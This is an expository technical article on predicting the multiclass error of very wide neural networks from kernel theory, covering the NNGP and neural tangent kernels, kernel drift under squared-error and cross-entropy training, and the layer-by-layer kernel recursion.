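# Predicting the multiclass error of infinitely wide neural networks from kernel theory

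## What is being predicted, and the ideas needed to predict it

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a number, called a class score, for each class the input might belong to. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, which is known as the argmax rule. Training adjusts the parameters on examples whose classes are already known. The important quantity is how often the trained classifier errs on new examples, which engineers normally measure by training the network and counting its mistakes on data they have kept aside. A calculation can replace much of this experiment if the network's layers are very wide and training stays in what theorists call the kernel regime. The trained network then behaves like regression with a fixed kernel, an older and simpler method whose errors can be analyzed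 mathematically.

Most of that analysis concerns a single numerical output. This is enough for two classes, where the sign of one score gives the label, but with C classes the label is the highest of C scores. The error in the scores themselves can still be computed from the kernel of a very wide trained network, because all classes share one kernel and the problem splits into C regressions of a familiar type. The rate of wrong labels is harder to predict because it depends on how all C scores vary together, and the formulas for it are approximations or rest on special assumptions about the data. The calculation does not apply to networks that leave the kernel regime.

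### Layers, width and random initialisation

The standard case is the fully connected network. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has C units and no nonlinearity, and its outputs are the class scores. The layers between the input and the last layer are the hidden layers, and the number of units in each is its width, m.

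Random initialisation means drawing all the weights and biases at random before training, usually from Gaussian distributions. The variance of the weights has to shrink in proportion to 1/m, or the sums over m units would grow without limit as the network widens. Two networks of the same design with different random draws start as different functions and generally remain different after training on the same data.

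A random network is a random function, and Gaussian processes are a natural way to describe random functions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If the mean is zero, the covariance k(x, x′) between the values at each pair of inputs x and x′ determines the whole distribution. This covariance is a kernel, meaning a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and whose matrix of values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues.

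### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel also provides a way to predict. Given n training inputs with a numerical target for each, kernel ridge regression returns at a new input x the value

f(x) = k(x, X) (K + δI)⁻¹ y

- x is the new input, and X stands for the n training inputs.
- k(x, X) is the row of n kernel values between x and each training input.
- K is the n × n matrix of kernel values among the training inputs.
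- δ is the ridge strength, the size of the penalty on complicated functions, and I is the identity matrix.
- y is the column of n training targets.

The formula is the solution of a least-squares problem with a penalty. When δ tends to 0, the method is called "ridgeless", and the fitted function passes exactly through every target if K has an inverse.

Suppose there are two training inputs, one from class A and one from class B, and the kernel equals 1 between an input and itself and 0.5 between the two. A new input has similarity 0.8 with the A example and 0.4 with the B example. With targets of 1 for the A example and 0 for the B example, the ridgeless formula gives a score of 0.8 for class A. Swapping the targets gives a score of 0 for class B, so the argmax rule chooses A. With a ridge of δ = 1, the scores fall to about 0.37 and 0.11. Together they are much further from the targets of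 1 and 0 for an A example, but the argmax rule still chooses A.

The same method works for any number of classes. A one-hot label is a vector with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the n one-hot labels form a matrix Y with C columns, one per class. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) derives the coefficients (K + δI)⁻¹Y by minimising the penalised squared error. The same inverse therefore works for every class, and each column of coefficients gives the scores for one class.

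### Two results about infinite width

The link between wide networks and kernels goes back to *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994), a University of Toronto technical report that later became a chapter of a 1996 book. A Bayesian prior over network weights is hard to interpret directly, so Neal studied which functions it makes likely. In a network with one hidden layer, the output at a given input is a bias plus a sum of m independent, identically distributed random terms, one per hidden unit. If each term has finite variance and the weights shrink at the right rate as m grows, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian in the limit. The same argument applies jointly to any finite set of inputs, so the random network converges to a Gaussian process.

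Neal (2022), in the lecture *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, lists two consequences of the infinite-width limit that matter for classifiers. Individual hidden units lose all importance, since each output weight tends to zero. Different output units also compute independent functions, although they all use the same hidden units. A very wide classifier with C classes therefore begins as C independent draws from one Gaussian process, whether C is 2 or 1,000.

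Christopher Williams followed Neal's work with *Computing with Infinite Networks*, which derived explicit kernels for two nonlinearities. Extending this work to deeper networks took another two decades. Deeper networks are harder because at any finite width the inputs to the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian, and the error might accumulate. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided this problem by letting the layers become infinite one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result with all the widths growing together, possibly at different rates, which is closer to what practitioners do. Their proof covers every nonlinearity that grows at most linearly. The covariance of the limiting process is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP)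 kernel, which can be computed recursively through the layers.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues also tested the kernel on image classification. They treated this as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others, and predicted with the formula above. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50,000 training images, the best ReLU kernel mislabelled 1.25% of test images and the best trained ReLU network 1.36%. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, the rates with 45,000 training images were 44.3% and 46.9%. The kernel made fewer errors on both datasets. However, the researchers measured these error rates on test images, and predicting them in advance from theory is a separate task.

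There is a second gap. The NNGP kernel describes networks before training. Using it for prediction corresponds to Bayesian inference or, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, observe, to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network. Ordinary training changes every layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that governs this case. For a single output, let ∂f(x)/∂θₚ be the rate at which the output at x changes with the parameter θₚ. Then

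Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

with the sum running over all parameters. The number Θ(x, x′) measures how far a training step that changes the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In a finite network this empirical neural tangent kernel depends on the random draw and drifts during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the widths go to infinity it settles to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel or NTK, and stays constant throughout training, under conditions that training on squared error meets. In one of their experiments, 200 steps of training visibly inflated the kernel of a network of width 500 and left that of a network of width 10,000 almost unchanged.

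If the kernel is constant, the end of training has an explicit form. Write f₀ for the random function that the network computes before training, and let k and K now contain values of the NTK. After long training on squared error the network computes

f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X) ]

The part before the bracket is ridgeless kernel regression. The bracket is what remains of the initial function after training has corrected it at the training inputs. It is zero at those inputs. Elsewhere, its average over initialisations is zero, but its value for a single network is not, however wide the network. Jacot and colleagues add that, in the infinite-width limit, a network with C outputs behaves like C separately trained networks with one output each. This is the strongest reason to expect results about a single score to carry over to many classes.

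The fixed-kernel description holds for networks trained with squared error. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy instead, and *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that the empirical NTK does not then converge to a fixed kernel. But Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, recover a constant kernel by adding a penalty or softening the labels. The kernel regime also does not capture everything that networks do, as *Beyond ReLU* (2025) acknowledges. Its main omission is feature learning, in which training substantially changes the network's internal representation and therefore the empirical NTK.

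### Squared error and wrong labels

Kernel theory works best for squared error, the mean squared difference between the scores and their targets. Users of a classifier care about the misclassification rate, the probability that the chosen label is wrong on a new example. These two measures can rank predictions very differently. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct, so the target is (1, 0, 0), and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The scores (2, 0, 0) give the correct label, while (0.4, 0.5, 0) give the wrong label but have a smaller squared error.

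| Scores for the three classes | Squared error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.218 | right |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.185 | wrong |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.222 | a three-way tie |

The scores in the top row give the right label, even though they are far from their targets and their squared error is hardly better than that of giving every class a score of one third. The scores in the middle row are closer to their targets but give the wrong label.

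A very small squared error guarantees a low misclassification rate, but a large squared error does not imply a high one. If a label is wrong, some wrong class scored at least as high as the correct one, and a little algebra shows that the squared differences must then add up to at least one half. The misclassification rate is therefore at most twice the expected sum of squared differences over the classes. This bound is uninformative once the expected sum reaches one half, and a classifier that outputs zero for every class already has a sum of 1.

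Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, showed that this is not an artefact of the chosen numbers. They studied two-class problems in a linear model with many more Gaussian features than training examples, using the smallest-norm solution that fits the labels exactly, which is also what ridgeless kernel regression computes. Depending on the degree of overparameterisation, this solution can succeed at both classification and regression, fail at both, or classify new points well while its squared error is close to that of always predicting zero. They explain this with survival, the fraction of the true signal that remains after fitting, and contamination, the spurious signal that the fit picks up from irrelevant features. *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* (2022) states that a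 correct sign needs only survival larger than contamination, whereas regression needs survival to approach 1. With C classes, the correct class's score must exceed C − 1 others, each with its own contamination, and it is not obvious how much of classification's two-class advantage over regression remains.

### Where the randomness comes from

The error of a network is ambiguous unless we specify which of three sources of randomness it is averaged over. The first is initialisation, which determines the function f₀ and so affects the bracket in the formula for the trained network. The second is the training sample, since another n examples from the same source, possibly with different label mistakes, would change K and y. The third is the test point, the new example that the classifier gets right or wrong.

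Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance of a prediction into a part due to initialisation alone, a part due to the training data alone, and a part due to their interaction. They computed each part for regression on the features of a random one-layer network, in the limit where the training set size n, the input dimension and the width grow in proportion. Squared error in such models can rise sharply when the network is just large enough to fit the training set. They traced this spike to the interaction part, so averaging the predictions over many initialisations, or over many training samples, removes it. Label noise makes the spike worse but does not cause it.

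The expected squared error at a test point is a squared bias plus a variance, plus any noise in the test label, and averaging this over test points gives the overall error. The misclassification rate does not decompose this way. Suppose that at some test point the correct class's score exceeds that of its only serious rival by 0.1 on average over initialisations, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If this lead is Gaussian, about 31% of individual networks label the point wrongly, while a classifier that averages the scores of many networks labels it correctly. Predicting the misclassification rate of a single network therefore requires the spread of the lead as well as its mean, and for more than two classes it requires the joint spread of all the leads.

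### The order of the calculation

The prediction of a multiclass error then proceeds as follows.

1. Check that the network is in the kernel regime, by measuring how far its empirical NTK moves during training.
2. Compute the kernel for the network's architecture and fit one score per class.
3. Predict the squared error of the scores from n, δ and the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which are the basic functions into which the kernel splits for a given data distribution and the weight it gives to each.
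4. Turn the means and spreads of the scores into the probability that a wrong class comes out highest.
5. Train real networks and compare.

Step 3 requires the data distribution, which is rarely known, so in practice an estimate from the training set alone often has to replace it. Steps 3 and 4 together also bear on how many classes a given number of examples can support, and on whether, as n grows without limit, the misclassification rate falls to the lowest value any rule could reach.

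## Checking that training stays in the kernel regime

Every later step of the calculation treats the kernel as fixed, so the first step is to check that training does not change it much. This depends on the network's width, the training loss, how long training lasts, and whether a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values. With squared error, a wide enough network stays in the kernel regime however long it trains, but with cross-entropy it can leave.

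### Why a wide network behaves like a linear model

Write θ for the list of all parameters and θ₀ for their values before training. If the network is smooth, a class score at x equals

f(x) = f₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the score at θ₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives at some point between θ₀ and θ. The first two terms are the network's linearisation. The empirical NTK is an inner product of gradients, so it stays put exactly when the gradients do. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, prove that the kernel is constant if and only if the score is linear in the parameters. They also give an approximate version. Call the size of H, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, the curvature. If the curvature stays below ε everywhere within distance R of θ₀, the kernel changes by at most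 the order of εR.

What remains is to find out how large ε and R are. Plenk and colleagues do the calculation for the smallest interesting network, with one hidden layer, a single number x as input, one output and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx)

The aⱼ and wⱼ start as independent standard Gaussian draws, and φ has bounded first and second derivatives. The score is linear in the output weights aⱼ, so we need to check only the hidden weights wⱼ. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼφ′(wⱼx)x/√m. The gradient has m such entries, each with a square of order 1/m, so its length is of order 1 at any width. The second derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼφ″(wⱼx)x²/√m, and mixed derivatives with respect to two different hidden weights are zero. H is therefore diagonal, and its size is that of its largest entry. The largest of m Gaussian draws grows only like √(log m), so the curvature is of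 order √(log m)/√m. At a width of 10,000, the largest aⱼ is typically about 4, so the curvature for an input of size 1 is about 0.04 or less if φ″ does not exceed 1.

The gradient sums small contributions from every hidden unit, while the curvature depends on the largest one. Liu and colleagues show that the same difference holds in deep networks. Within any fixed distance of θ₀, the curvature is of order 1/√m up to powers of log m, where m is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Their result covers convolutional networks, whose width is the number of channels, and networks with residual connections.

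In a wide network, each weight moves by only about 1/√m during training, but the m weights together move a distance R of order 1. Liu and colleagues therefore point out that the popular explanation of the kernel regime, that the parameters hardly move, depends on how one measures movement. Widening the network does not shrink R to zero, because the score must change from f₀(x) to its target y, and this requires R to be at least |f₀(x) − y| divided by the largest gradient length along the way. The kernel stays constant because the curvature goes to zero as the network widens. The quadratic term in the expansion is at most half of R² times the curvature, so it also goes to zero.

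### Squared error

The argument assumes without proof that R stays bounded throughout training. This is true for squared error. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that the scores of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initialisation. The empirical NTK also drifts by at most order 1/√m. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue λmin of the NTK matrix on the training inputs to be positive and the learning rate to be below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmax is the largest eigenvalue.

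The bound holds for all time because the targets are finite. If η is the learning rate, the linearised scores on the training inputs X at time t are

f_t(X) = Y + exp(−ηKt) [f₀(X) − Y]

so the distance to the targets shrinks exponentially and the parameters come to rest.

In practice the drift is smaller than the bound. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and found that the relative change in the kernel fell with width at nearly 1/m. However, the finite network's kernel at initialisation differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√m, which is larger. At moderate widths, predictions are therefore closer when they use the kernel measured in the network before training instead of the infinite-width formula, and a small drift during training does not guarantee that the infinite-width formula fits. The linearisation error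 also grows with n, although a wider network can offset this. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer stayed close to its linearisation when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

A convenient measure of drift, used by Liu and colleagues, is the largest value of ‖K_t − K₀‖/‖K₀‖ during training, where K_t is the matrix of empirical NTK values on n inputs at time t and the norm is the Frobenius norm. With C classes, the matrix has size nC × nC, with a row and a column for each pair of an input and a class. In the infinite-width limit, the entries that link different classes vanish and the others are the same for every class. Neither holds exactly at finite width, so a multiclass check should look at the entries between classes as well as the drift. A binary classifier with a single output has no such entries. Repeating the measurement at two or three widths is also useful,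 since a drift that does not shrink with width suggests one of the causes described below.

### Cross-entropy with one-hot labels

Cross-entropy uses the softmax function to turn the C scores into probabilities, with class c getting exp(f_c)/Σ_k exp(f_k). The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With a one-hot label, the loss is zero only if that probability is exactly 1, which no finite scores achieve. Training can therefore always lower the loss by raising the correct score further above the others, so there are no finite target scores at which the parameters would stop moving.

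*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, by Zixiong Yu, Songtao Tian and Guhan Chen, proves that the empirical NTK moves away from the NTK during training. The theorem covers two-class problems and ReLU networks with a single output score, with or without residual connections, trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the n training inputs, which Yu, Tian and Chen prove is positive. Then at some time during training, the empirical NTK differs from the NTK by at least λ₀/(2n²) for some pair of inputs. This bound does not depend on the width m, so widening the network does not remove the gap.

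The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the gap stays below λ₀/(2n²) for every pair of training inputs at all times. The matrix has n² entries, so the two matrices differ by at most λ₀/2 in total, and the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical NTK matrix never drops below λ₀/2.
2. Let uᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label of example i. The loss falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2) Σᵢ uᵢ². It cannot level off above zero, because then the uᵢ would not all be small and the loss would keep falling at a steady rate until it became negative.
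3. So the loss tends to zero, and every training score tends to plus or minus infinity.
4. Each score is a sum of m terms, one per unit of the last hidden layer, and each term is an output weight times the output of its unit. If the sum is unbounded, so is some unit's output or some output weight. The squares of both enter the empirical NTK as positive terms, the weight's through the gradient of the unit's bias. The kernel therefore grows without bound, which contradicts the supposition.

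The theorem establishes less than its title suggests because its proof is by contradiction. It shows that the kernel must leave a small neighbourhood of the NTK at some point. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the kernel then goes to infinity, since steps 2 to 4 rest on a premise that turns out to be false. With 60,000 training images, the size of MNIST, the guaranteed gap is only λ₀ divided by 7.2 billion, far too small to change a prediction by itself.

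The experiments show a much larger effect. In the first, Yu and colleagues placed six points evenly around a circle, gave them alternating labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The scores at all six points kept growing in magnitude, and the kernel visibly changed during training, although at initialisation it had already settled by that width. In the second, they trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and the kernel values at three chosen images rose over 100,000 epochs. Each training run used a single width, so neither experiment shows how much extra width would have delayed the change.

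Extra width probably keeps training in the kernel regime for much longer. In a linearised model with one training example and a kernel value of 1, the lead f of the correct class grows at the rate 1/(1 + exp(f)), so f is roughly the logarithm of the training time t. It is about 11.5 after 100,000 units of time and 23 after ten billion. The parameters move a distance equal to f, and multiplying this distance by the curvature of a network with one hidden layer of width m gives a kernel drift of order (log t)/√m, up to logarithms of m. By this rough estimate, squaring the training time requires only four times the width to keep the drift the same.

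This is also why earlier positive results do not conflict with the theorem. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ji and Telgarsky and by Taheri and Thrampoulidis, who fix the training time and let the width grow. The network then ends with finite loss and finite scores, and the distance R that its parameters travel has a limit that does not depend on m. The divergence theorem instead applies when training time grows at a fixed width. Which result describes a given network depends on whether its training stopped early enough for its width.

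An experiment that Liu and colleagues ran for another purpose bears directly on this. They drew 60 points in three classes from three clusters on a line and trained networks with one hidden layer by cross-entropy on one-hot labels, with no penalty, until the loss fell below 0.0001. At that loss the correct score leads by about nine. Over widths from 30 to 1,000,000, the drift in the kernel of the scores shrank towards zero as the width grew. The kernel regime therefore held with three classes and cross-entropy, even at a very low loss. Lee and colleagues report a milder version of the problem when training on all ten MNIST digits with cross-entropy. Some scores grew without limit late in training, and the linearisation became much worse if it had already diverged from the network before then.

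### Keeping the scores finite

If infinite scores cause the linearisation to fail, making the best scores finite should prevent the failure. Plenk and colleagues prove this for two remedies. The first adds the penalty ½δ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls every parameter towards its initial value. Here δ is the ridge strength of the first section, because for squared error (with the usual factor of one half) this penalty turns an infinitely wide network into kernel ridge regression with ridge δ. The second remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and 0s of a one-hot label by numbers strictly between them. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, so the ideal score for the correct class exceeds the others by log 91, or about 4.5. With either remedy, the network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m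 at every input in a bounded region and at every time, where c depends on the architecture.

With the penalty, the proof bounds the curvature of the total loss with respect to the parameters. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so it adds no negative curvature, and the penalty adds δ in every direction. The network's own curvature can subtract only an amount that shrinks like (log m)^c/√m. Once m is large enough, the total curvature is at least δ/2 in every direction, so the gradient decays exponentially and the parameters stop at a finite distance from θ₀. The rest of the proof is the same as for squared error. The proof requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, and treats training as gradient flow.

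The distance in the penalised proof is proportional to n/δ, which gives an error bound that grows like (n/δ)³ for small penalties. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01 that is 10¹⁵, which no realistic width can offset. The label-smoothing proof is worse when there are many classes, because it contains a factor of the form exp(−L/p), where L bounds the initial loss and p is the smallest target probability. Smoothing spread evenly over the C classes gives p = 0.1/C in the example above, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of classes. The penalised bound has no such factor. Real networks need far smaller widths than these, but the theorems establish only what happens in the limit, so a prediction for a particular network still needs the measurement.

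Plenk and colleagues made that measurement on the odd-or-even MNIST task, also with a four-layer network. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the empirical NTK diverged, as it had for Yu and colleagues. Label smoothing made it converge, though to values noticeably different from the initial ones. A penalty of δ = 0.01 kept it almost constant, even at a fairly low width. They also confirmed that the kernel of the scores stays constant on a one-dimensional problem with three classes. The MNIST task has only two classes, so the evidence on real images does not yet cover the multiclass case.

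Ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero instead of θ₀, is not a substitute. Its penalty is already positive at initialisation, so the first step of the proof fails. Plenk and colleagues cite a result of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that gradient flow with weight decay drives an infinitely wide network to the zero function. This restriction matters in practice because engineers routinely use weight decay and rarely use the penalty towards θ₀.

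### Softmax as part of the loss

In the kernel regime, the kernel of the scores before softmax stays constant during training, but the kernel of the probabilities does not. Liu and colleagues show why. When a nonlinear function φ is applied to a wide network's score f, the second derivatives of φ(f) contain the term φ″(f) g gᵀ by the chain rule, where g is the gradient of f. The length of g is of order 1 at every width, so this term does not shrink as width grows, and the curvature does not vanish. In their three-class experiment, the kernel after softmax changed substantially at every width, while the kernel before softmax, computed from the same parameters, became nearly constant as width grew.

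Plenk and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the network's last layer linear and treating softmax as the first step of computing the loss. The training procedure is identical, and one can apply softmax to the linearised scores afterwards.

With a constant kernel and the penalty δ, the trained scores solve an explicit equation. Write f(x) for the vector of C scores, pᵢ for the target vector of example i, and Θ for the NTK:

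f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/δ) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) [pᵢ − softmax(f(xᵢ))]

The unknown f appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point equation. Solving it numerically for the scores at the n training inputs is a convex problem with a single solution, which then determines the score at any other x. Replacing softmax(f(xᵢ)) with f(xᵢ) in the bracket gives kernel ridge regression, which fits each class separately. Softmax mixes the scores of all C classes, so the problem no longer splits into C separate regressions, but it still uses a single kernel, as in the two-class case.

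In the two-example calculation from the first section, ridge regression with δ = 1 gave scores of about 0.37 and 0.11. With the same δ and zero initial scores, the softmax kernel classifier gives 0.16 and −0.16, which is a 58% probability for class A. Lowering δ to 0.01 changes the scores to 1.34 and −1.34 and the probability to 94%. The predicted label is A in all three cases. As δ shrinks further, the softmax scores keep growing in magnitude, roughly as the logarithm of 1/δ.

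With one-hot labels the classifier also has a probabilistic reading. Suppose that a label arises by adding independent noise to each class score and taking the highest:

label = argmax_c [F(x)_c + τ ε_c]

If the ε_c follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws, the probability of each label is exactly the softmax of F(x)/τ. If F also has a Gaussian process prior with mean τf₀ and the NTK as covariance, the most probable F given the training labels is τ times the scores of the trained network, provided τ² = δ. A penalty of δ = 0.01 therefore amounts to assuming label noise of scale 0.1, and the argmax rule picks the most likely label under that noise.

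Label smoothing without a penalty has a simpler result under the formula that Plenk and colleagues give for this case. Training ends with the softmax probabilities equal to the targets, so on every training input the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by the same amount, which is 4.5 in the ten-class example. Adding a common number to all the scores does not change the argmax. Apart from what remains of f₀, the infinitely wide network therefore chooses the same labels as ridgeless regression on one-hot targets, and the problem again splits into C separate regressions. Theory built for squared error should apply to such a classifier with little change.

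### Training past the kernel regime

Without a penalty or smoothing, cross-entropy has no finite solution, but the ratios between the scores can still converge. Plenk and colleagues cite Soudry and colleagues and Lyu and Li, among others, on what those ratios are. A classifier's margin is the smallest difference, over all training examples, between the correct score and the highest other score, measured relative to the size of the parameters. Prolonged training leads towards maximum-margin solutions in models that are linear in their parameters, and in networks where multiplying every parameter by a number multiplies the scores by a power of that number.

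If the width goes to infinity before the training time does, the model is the linearisation, and its limit is a maximum-margin classifier with the NTK, which is a support vector machine. The initial function f₀ no longer affects the classifier in this limit, because it stays the same size while the learned part grows. If the width is finite and training never stops, the margin is that of the network's own parameters, and no fixed kernel describes the result. With two classes, the support vector machine agrees with ridgeless regression on targets of 1 and −1 when every training example lies exactly at the margin, as in the two-example calculation, but in general it depends only on the examples closest to the boundary.

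Convergence to the maximum margin is logarithmically slow, so there is a long period between an ordinary stopping point and this limit when neither the early linearised network nor the maximum-margin solution describes the scores well.

### Scaling, learning rate, narrow layers and attention

The calculation above depends on the factor 1/√m in front of the output sum. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) uses 1/m instead. Each hidden unit then contributes so little that its weights must move by an amount of order 1 to change the score by an amount of order 1. This changes the derivatives φ′(wⱼx), and therefore the kernel, at any width, so the infinite-width limit has feature learning. Training in this limit moves a whole probability distribution over hidden units. Bach and Chizat show that, under conditions on the initial distribution and the nonlinearity,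 if this distribution converges, it converges to a global optimum. Their result covers one hidden layer and includes neither a convergence rate nor a kernel for predicting test errors.

Scaling can also push a network into the kernel regime. Liu and colleagues discuss a method from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that multiplies the whole output by a large number α. If the initial scores are zero, this works for a network of any width. But it is equivalent to dividing the labels by α, which Liu and colleagues note is not done in practice, and training a rescaled network generally leads to a different solution.

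The linearised model diverges if the learning rate η is too large. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, which exceeds 1 in size when η > 2/λ. A network that stays finite when trained above this threshold is therefore no longer following its linearisation. Under the standard convention, where the weights have variance of order 1/m and the formula has no factor 1/√m, the threshold also depends on the width m. Liu and colleagues calculate that the empirical NTK then grows in proportion to m, so the largest safe learning rate falls as 1/m. A learning rate that is safe for one network will therefore be too large once the network is made wide enough.

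One narrow layer is enough to take a network out of the kernel regime, even if the layers around it are very wide. In networks with three hidden layers, Liu and colleagues kept the outer two at 10,000 units and varied the middle one from 3 to 1,000. The kernel's drift fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width. The relevant m in any check is therefore the width of the narrowest layer.

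Attention layers, the main component of transformers, may be harder still. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* studies a simplified attention step followed by a ReLU network with one hidden layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance between the trained model and its infinite-width prediction fell steadily with width for the ReLU network alone, but not when the attention step was added. The paper's theorem guarantees a small distance only at widths above 10²⁴ on MNIST and 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10, because the attention step cubes the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between inputs. These widths come from an upper bound on the error, so smaller ones may also be enough. The attention step also has no trainable parameters and mixes the whole training set, whereas a transformer's attention works among the parts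 of a single input. The experiment is a good reason to measure the drift in any network with attention before trusting a kernel prediction, but it does not rule the prediction out.

### How far the theory reaches for classifiers

The theorem of Yu and colleagues shows that no fixed kernel describes a network of given width trained indefinitely with cross-entropy on one-hot labels. This is narrower than their conclusion that the NTK is a poor tool for studying classification. The theorem does not apply to classifiers trained on squared error, and it allows the kernel of a wide network to stay nearly constant if training stops at a small positive loss, as in the three-class experiment of Liu and colleagues. The proof covers only two classes, but its mechanism extends to more, because a softmax probability of 1 requires an infinite gap between the correct class's logit and the others for any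 number of classes.

The reply by Plenk and colleagues is mathematically convincing and answers the objection for networks trained with a penalty towards θ₀. It is less relevant to the classifiers engineers actually build, which usually have no such penalty. Whether those classifiers stay in the kernel regime depends on their width and stopping time, and can be checked by measuring how much the kernel of the scores drifts over the whole run. When the drift is small, the method to use depends on how the network was trained. In the table, "softmax kernel classifier" means the fixed-point equation above, and the kernel is always the NTK.

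| Loss and labels | Length of training | Penalty towards θ₀ | Kernel method that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Any, to convergence | None | Ridgeless regression, plus what remains of f₀ |
| Squared error | To convergence | δ | Kernel ridge regression with ridge δ, plus what remains of f₀ |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot | Fixed, with large width | None | Softmax regression with the kernel, stopped at the same time |
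| Cross-entropy, one-hot | Unlimited, after width goes to infinity | None | Maximum-margin classifier (support vector machine) |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot | Unlimited, at fixed width | None | None, because the kernel moves |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot | To convergence | δ | Softmax kernel classifier with strength δ |
| Cross-entropy, smoothed | To convergence | None | Ridgeless regression on the logarithms of the smoothed labels, plus what remains of f₀ |

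## Computing the kernel and fitting one score per class

If the drift measurement shows that the kernel stays nearly constant during training, we can compute it from the network's architecture and the variances of its initial weights. For a fully connected network, a short recursion through the layers gives both the NNGP kernel and the NTK. We then use one n × n matrix of kernel values to compute the scores for every class.

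### The recursion

The formulas below need both kernels at once, so write Q for the NNGP kernel and Θ for the NTK. The K of the earlier formulas can stand for either. Suppose that every weight in a layer with N inputs equals σ_w/√N times a standard Gaussian parameter, and every bias equals σ_b times another. Let d be the dimension of the input. For the weighted sums in the first layer, the NNGP kernel is

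Q¹(x, x′) = σ_w² x·x′/d + σ_b²

and each later layer l follows from the one before:

Qˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

Here φ is the nonlinearity, and u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Qˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Qˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Qˡ⁻¹(x, x′). The expectation appears because a weighted sum in layer l averages over all the units of layer l − 1, and with infinitely many independent units, that average converges to its expected value.

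The NTK starts from the same place, Θ¹ = Q¹, and then follows

Θˡ(x, x′) = Qˡ(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] Θˡ⁻¹(x, x′)

The first term comes from layer l's own parameters. The gradient with respect to a weight is proportional to the output of the unit that the weight multiplies, so summing products of these gradients gives the covariance Qˡ. The second term comes from the earlier layers. Their parameters affect layer l only through the nonlinearity, so their gradients include its derivative φ′. A network with L hidden layers has the kernels Qᴸ⁺¹ and Θᴸ⁺¹. *Beyond ReLU* writes the recursion as a sum over layers, where each layer's term is its NNGP kernel multiplied by the derivative factors of the layers above it.

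For ReLU both expectations have closed forms, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work by Cho and Saul. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is Qˡ⁻¹(x, x′)/√(Qˡ⁻¹(x, x) Qˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)). Then

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = √(Qˡ⁻¹(x, x) Qˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/(2π)

E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] = (π − θ)/(2π)

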